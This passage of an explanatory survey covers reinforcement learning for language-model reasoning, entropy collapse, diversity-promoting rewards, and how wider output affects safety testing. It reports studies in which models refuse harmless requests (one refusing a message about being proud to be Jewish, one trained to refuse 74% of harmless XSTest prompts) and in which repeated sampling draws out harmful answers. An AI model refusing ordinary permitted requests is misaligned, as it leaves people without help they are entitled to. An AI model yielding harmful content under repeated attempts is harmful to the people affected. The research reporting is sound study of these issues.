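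Training before reinforcement learning also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares two routes from the same pretraining checkpoint. Applying reinforcement learning directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while applying it after supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions mainly raised pass@1. Longer reinforcement learning can also help. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the 2025 project ProRL prolonged this stage and widened the range of problems a model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but the gains levelled off on others.

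### The dispute in late 2026

Results from the autumn of 2026 are still mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training, and finds that the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall may reflect a single problem, since the two figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30.

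Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They still conclude that training only made existing knowledge easier to reach, partly because the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake did not become clearer.

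*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model can do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that the model samples some complete solutions. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some that had mastered every component skill still failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough for them to start improving.

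This account fits most of the evidence. Yue and colleagues tested models on problems the base model could often already solve, so there was little to discover. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave their models easier problems that led up to the hard ones. Reinforcement learning can sometimes go beyond the base model, but in many ordinary runs it doesn't. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as going beyond the base model, since a solution that never appears in 1,024 attempts may still have a tiny probability.

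### Falling entropy and rising reward

While training narrows the model's solutions, its entropy over the next token usually falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that in runs with no measure to control entropy, performance $R$ follows entropy $H$ closely:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. When entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than $b-a$. Entropy falls early in training. According to a 2025 summary of the paper on Leon Ericsson's site, after 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The formula gives nearly the same figure for a model that starts at an entropy of 0.3 and loses 73% of it, which should have made 76% of its possible gain.

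The cause is similar to the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe for whole answers. Reinforcing a successful token concentrates the distribution if the model already chose that token 90% of the time, but spreads it out if the model chose it only 5% of the time. The first case dominates in practice, so entropy falls. Cui and colleagues therefore limit the effect of the few tokens that contribute most to the fall, either by leaving them out of some updates (Clip-Cov) or by applying a KL penalty to them alone (KL-Cov). verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's guide to running these methods in an open-source training library, reports that KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

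These gains also show that the ceiling comes from a particular training method, not from the model. More entropy does not always help, however. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several algorithms and finds that accuracy does not follow entropy. One algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH-500 at 7 billion parameters, not far below the best score of 77.2%. The accuracy of a Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite of entropy collapse, in which entropy rises so far that noise drowns out the learning signal.

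Token entropy rises whether a model changes its wording or its method, so it is a poor measure of whether the model is trying different proofs.

### Rewarding rare answers

Sinha and colleagues attribute diversity collapse to the larger updates that frequent answers receive. They propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the share of attempts in the group that produced it. If eight attempts produce correct answer A five times, correct answer B once and wrong answers twice, the method divides the reward for each A by 5/8 and the reward for B by 1/8.

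| Answer | Ordinary reward | Ordinary advantage | Scaled reward | Scaled advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, five times | 1 | +0.25 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| B, once | 1 | +0.25 | 8 | +6 |
| Wrong, twice | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −2 |

(These are the advantages before GRPO's usual rescaling.) Training now lowers the probability of answer A, even though A is correct, until B's probability matches it. In theory, training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

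The team tested this on puzzles with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers that the trained model found. Compared with GRPO, the share rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional shapes, and from 9.5% to 61% for logical rules. In a search for molecules, the trained model found 7,371 that passed a quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for the established method. These are among the largest gains in variety from any change to the training objective. But the causal-graph result depends on the settings. The 44% is the highest share from 15 combinations of group size and a cap on the scaling, which gave results as low as 18% with no steady trend.

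The method also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Comparing final answers cannot help with an ordinary mathematics problem, because all correct attempts share one answer and receive the same scaled reward, so GRPO's rescaling cancels the change. The method would have to count different ways of solving the problem instead, which no simple check can do.

Count-based bonuses are a gentler version of the same idea. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, by Song and colleagues, uses bonuses of this kind. In the textbook form, an answer seen $N$ times earns an extra reward proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the hundredth appearance earns a tenth of the first one's bonus. Because the bonus shrinks as the count grows, a wrong answer soon earns little from being repeated.

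### Matching a distribution

Other fixes change what training pulls the model towards. Li and colleagues' forward KL method needs only samples from the starting model, so developers don't have to keep a reference model running during training.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* gives each attempt in a group a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the attempt's reward, and penalises the gap between these targets and the model's own relative preferences. With two right and two wrong attempts and $\alpha=0.5$, each right one has a target of 44% and each wrong one 6%. If the model strongly favours one of the right attempts, the penalty moves it back towards an even split between the two.

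The method raised a score for solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% on hard optimisation puzzles such as route planning, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. On versions with images, the score rose from 38.4% to 43.1%, and performance on mathematics improved by 2.0%. The paper attributes the gains to the forward KL, but its algorithm minimises squared error, which is symmetric between the model and the target. The forward and reverse KL are also nearly equal when the model is close to the target. The results therefore support matching a spread of good answers, but are weak evidence about which divergence is better.

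The reverse KL did better in a direct comparison. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with each penalty and measured pass@16.

| Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 |

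Yao and colleagues suggest that the forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. Many steps in a proof have only one continuation that works, and a model that spreads probability over others at those steps will make more mistakes. The evidence comes from one small model, and a variant that subtracted an average penalty reversed the result on MATH-500. The result also doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who apply the forward KL only to correct answers on problems the model has mastered, whereas Yao and colleagues apply it everywhere.

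Where the penalty enters the calculation may matter as much as its direction. The usual method penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference model. Yao and colleagues also penalize it for the departures that follow, since an early token changes everything after it. This raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 51.3% to 63.9% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Two approaches presented at ICML 2026 instead change what the penalty preserves. *Anchored Policy Optimization* preserves the set of continuations that the reference model gave high probability, but not their proportions, and *SAGE* reshapes the reference distribution to favour less-used methods.

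### What carries over to preference tuning

In preference tuning too, a model must sample a good answer before it can learn from it. REDIPO gets around this by using ideas from the base model, which serve much the same purpose as the worked combinations that Qu's models needed. Stopping early should also carry over to preference tuning, as should training less on prompts whose answers are already good, although whether an answer is good then depends on a reward model's score.

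Bonuses for rare answers are much riskier with a reward model than with a checker. A checker rejects novel wrong answers, but a reward model approves some of them. Suppose one unusual answer in ten is good, and the reward model approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 unusual answers, it approves nine good and nine bad, so half of the answers the bonus reinforces are bad, compared with none under a perfect checker.

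Inverse probability scaling has a further problem when scores are graded rather than simply right or wrong. It makes an answer's probability proportional to its reward, so an answer scoring 5 out of 10 appears half as often as one scoring 10. If a prompt has 10 excellent answers scoring 10 and 100 mediocre ones scoring 5, the model would give a mediocre one 83% of the time. Sinha and colleagues themselves warn that more diversity can preserve undesirable answers if the reward does not penalise them enough. A developer could set a quality threshold first and spread probability only among the answers above it, as MARA does, but the result would still depend on how a reward model scores unusual answers, which appear least often in its training data. For harmful requests, a novel answer may be a new way of complying, so a scoring mistake there would do more harm than a dull story.

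## What wider output costs in safety

Any method that widens a model's output, not just a bonus for rare answers, poses a safety risk. It makes unlikely answers more likely to appear, including some that safety training had made rare.

### The case for a narrow model

A model that always gives the same answer to a request is easy to test, because the developer can read that answer once and know what every user who sends the request will get. A model with hundreds of possible answers may give a safe one during testing and a dangerous one to a user.

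Users are also more likely to see a rare failure if they repeat a request. Suppose one answer in 1,000 to some harmful request is unsafe, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is then about 1.6% in 16 attempts and 63% in 1,000. A curious user might try 16 times, and someone with a short script can easily try 1,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeated attempts affect the chance of getting a harmful answer. They sent 313 harmful requests to five tuned models, without any jailbreak (wording meant to get round safety training). They took one answer to each request at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and 10,000 at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one answer a judge model rated harmful.

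| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 answers per request, the judge's mistakes add up too. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would count about 63% of requests as failures even for a perfectly safe model. Given Olmo's figure, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, so mistakes probably don't explain the high figures for the Llama models, unless the judge wrongly flags their refusals much more often.

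The same results count against relying on narrow output as a safeguard. All five models had already undergone post-training, and Olmo 3's final Instruct model keeps only about a third of its base model's variety. Tuning made its usual answers more alike but did not eliminate the rare harmful ones.

Even if a developer fixed the temperature at 0, users would still word their requests differently. Angell and colleagues used another model to paraphrase each request 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A narrow model can also settle on a harmful answer to a particular wording, and then everyone who uses that wording gets it.

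### Variety where it does no harm

Supporters of wider output can reply that a model doesn't need the same amount of variety for every kind of request. It could refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still suggest ten different things to do on a rainy Sunday.

In the entropy formula given earlier, $q$ is the probability of a good answer. For a harmful request, the good answers are the safe ones, so $q$ has to be extremely close to 1. The spread among them, $H(\pi\mid G)$, hardly matters, because varying the wording of a refusal does no harm. For a harmless request, the developer wants both $q$ and the spread to be high. The formula doesn't connect the spread on one prompt with $q$ on another, but the model uses the same weights for both prompts, so training on stories may change how it responds to a request for malware.

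Separating them requires reliably telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and a model misjudges 1% of each kind. It refuses 99 harmful requests and answers only one, but it also refuses 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. In practice, most mistakes will involve borderline requests, which is why benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

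*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on both kinds of mistake. These are some of its OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, but 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. Qwen's result shows that a small model can do well on both, at least on this benchmark. The study shows that models can separate the requests, but it took one answer per prompt at temperature 0, so it doesn't show whether they can still do so while giving varied answers.

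A model can also base refusals on the wrong features of a message. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, apparently because the message mentioned a religious and ethnic group.

Even if the two rates are only weakly correlated across models, improving one in a given model can worsen the other. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests cut its average rate of unsafe answers across several tests from 26% to 0.1%, but raised its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests from 2% to 74%. A model like that can't give very varied answers to borderline questions, because it mostly refuses them.

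### Harmful answers on average

Wider output could make a model less safe in three ways that are easy to confuse. The model might give more harmful answers on average, it might respond less consistently to the same request, or its test results might be weaker evidence that it is safe. The last two can happen even if the average doesn't change.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared average harm across several training methods. They started with a supervised version of LLaMA-7B and trained copies of it with PPO (the classic RLHF algorithm), DPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad. They also used a reward model to select the best of 16 answers from the supervised model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered at temperature 0.1, then at 1.0. Only the first test set resembles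 the safety training data.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 17.4 → 19.5 | 57.9 → 58.1 | 91.4 → 91.3 |
| Best of 16 | 13.3 → 8.0 | 54.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 73.9 |
| ORPO | 7.4 → 8.5 | 39.0 → 41.6 | 50.1 → 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.5 → 4.0 | 31.2 → 28.6 | 37.1 → 34.3 |
| PPO | 6.1 → 5.2 | 18.0 → 17.9 | 0.4 → 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.9 → 1.5 | 12.6 → 11.0 | 2.6 → 2.4 |

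By an embedding measure, every training method except ORPO made answers less varied than the supervised model's, and the supervised model and ORPO were also among the least safe. The supervised model's low safety score is weak evidence that variety reduces safety, because that model was not trained on safety examples, while the four copies trained from it were. ORPO's safety also carried over poorly to new data. Its overall safety score at temperature 1 was 22 points lower on BeaverTails than on the familiar set, compared with a drop of 7 points for DPO.

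Changing only the temperature is a cleaner test. The higher setting made answers clearly more varied under every method, yet the rate of harmful answers fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Most of the changes were small, but PPO's rate on DataAdvisor rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. PPO also refused more harmless requests on one test set (5.2%, up from 0.9%).

Variety helped the best-of-16 method on all three sets, presumably because 16 nearly identical answers leave the reward model little to choose from. *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, an ICML 2026 paper, likewise finds that less varied candidate pools can make best-of-many selection less safe.

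Temperature's effect on safety varies by model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising it from 0 to 0.7 always made the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

Training for variety changes the weights, so we can't tell from temperature results whether it is safe. The direct evidence is limited and mixed. REDIPO left attack success rates roughly unchanged, while DDPO, trained on Reddit stories, raised them sharply.

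### Refusals that change between attempts

A model's average rate of complying with harmful requests can stay the same while the number of requests that succeed after repeated tries rises. Suppose a model at temperature 0 always complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest. At temperature 1, it complies half the time with 20 of them and never with the other 80. The average is 10% in both cases, but someone who tries each request five times gets a harmful answer to about 19 of them at temperature 1, compared with 10 at temperature 0.

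Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at six temperatures and three levels of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. A panel of six judge models assessed about 322,000 answers. Higher temperatures made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, with the flip rate reaching 53% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly.

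Quantisation was less of a problem. Storing the weights in 4 bits left attack success the same or lower for seven of the nine models, although it rose from 18.5% to 36.0% for SmolLM3-3B, the weakest to begin with. Combining quantisation with a high temperature generally did no more damage than expected from their separate effects.

That finding doesn't cover every form of compression. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters after compressing the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text so far. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity barely changed, so a developer who checked only ordinary quality scores would have missed the loss.

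To see which refusals change, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7–12 billion parameters and sampled 20 answers to each request at temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label. Counting partial help as a refusal lowered the average across the models from 25% to 11%, so more than half of these inconsistent results depended on treating partial help as a separate label.

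Most of the unstable decisions concerned unclear cases. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of those about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. This supports the idea of separable variety, because models can refuse very consistently in clear cases. It also suggests that a test of only obviously harmful requests will overstate how stable a model is.

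A low temperature helps but doesn't make a model fully predictable. Even at temperature 0, labels changed for 5–12% of requests, partly because of small numerical differences between runs and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text five times for only 18% of requests. Larsen also reports that for requests that a model sometimes complied with, a user would typically need about two attempts to get compliance. But 20 answers per request are usually too few to catch behavior that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

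### What a clean test can guarantee

How many answers a developer needs to sample depends on what the test is for. Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 90% of the time, and the majority of three did so 95% of the time. A few samples are therefore enough to learn what a model usually does.

Ruling out a rare failure takes many more tests of the same wording. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% at roughly $n=3/p$, so a developer needs about that many answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$. At that confidence, 100 refusals in a row rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without a failure. A model that always gave the same answer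 to a given wording would need only one test per wording.

Better statistical methods can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate rare failures. Angell and colleagues estimated failure rates of around one in 10,000 from about 500 answers, although their method needs access to the model's weights. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the riskiest requests in a small test to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. Its forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the misuse cases. That is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when the harm is serious.

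Wider output makes safety testing less reliable if it adds unsafe answers that the test is unlikely to sample. A floor on the average reward, as in QEMPO, would not rule out one terrible answer in 10,000. A developer would need a separate limit on how often the model answers harmful requests unsafely, and would need to sample each request repeatedly to check that the limit holds.

### Variety during safety training

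So far variety has appeared mainly as a risk to manage, but it may also help a model learn where the line is. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about a request before answering it. Their method, TARS, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model lightly on about 3,600 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which need not all be safe.
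2. Collect harmful requests, ordinary harmless ones, and harmless ones that look harmful. Some of the harmful requests come from Rainbow Teaming.
3. Run reinforcement learning with a safety reward for the harmful requests and a separate helpfulness reward for the others.

Kim and colleagues compared light fine-tuning (three passes through the examples) with heavier fine-tuning (six passes at about three times the learning rate). After reinforcement learning, the lightly tuned model had a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. They attribute this to the greater variety of its answers before reinforcement learning, which allowed the training to find more helpful responses to harmless requests. The same argument for exploration applies in mathematics.

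When the team trained the model only on harmful requests, the reward soon levelled off and the model fell back on short refusals, even for harmless requests. A blanket refusal earns the highest safety score, so this training didn't encourage better responses. Adding harmless requests that looked harmful reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe. The finished model also reasoned for longer about ambiguous topics, using about 457 tokens on requests for advice that needs a professional, compared with 290 on requests for hate speech.

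Variety is a plausible explanation, but heavier fine-tuning may have harmed the model in other ways, such as by making it memorise the examples. The model that showed this variety was also only halfway through training, so the result doesn't show that the finished assistant gives varied answers.

Varying the wording of refusals in safety training seems to reduce unnecessary refusals a little. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced the stock refusal in its training examples with 15 different phrasings and kept the explanations that followed. Models trained on these examples answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. Models trained on only the explanations, with no refusal statement, did better still. This may be because a model can easily learn to produce a stock phrase in response to alarming words, but has to address the actual request to explain a refusal.

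According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests but trained GPT-5 Thinking with "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the output is safe. The acceptable answers to a borderline request can then include partial help or general information as well as a refusal. This leaves more room for variety but makes the answers harder to check, because an evaluator has to judge how much each one reveals.

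### Larger models, conversations and agents

Most of these experiments used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Evidence on the largest models comes mainly from their developers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal of any recent model. This is encouraging for separable variety because it suggests that a large model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. But these scores measure only refusal and harm, so a model could earn them while giving everyone the same few answers.

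A developer can also use classifiers, separate from the model, to block dangerous exchanges. In the earlier example, if a classifier caught 90% of unsafe answers and its misses were independent, the chance of at least one getting through in 1,000 attempts would fall from 63% to about 10%. But classifiers can also block too much. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its classifiers for Fable 5.1 would keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses because the model's greater ability in cybersecurity called for a wider safety margin.

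Long conversations are harder to test than single requests. A model with ten possible replies per turn has 100,000 possible paths through five turns, even if the user follows a fixed script, and in practice each reply can also change what the user asks next. Anthropic tests conversations of several turns and found that Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than was desirable for reducing harm. Angell and colleagues tested only single requests to models that don't reason before answering, and Kim and colleagues also used single requests.

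Harmful output is an even greater concern in agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. A user can ignore a bad suggestion in a chat, but an agent may delete files before the user can step in. If each step had an independent one in 1,000 chance of a harmful action, a 100-step task would have about a 10% chance of at least one. None of the temperature experiments described here measured this cumulative risk. Varied output can still be useful to agents, because trying a different approach often helps when the first one fails.
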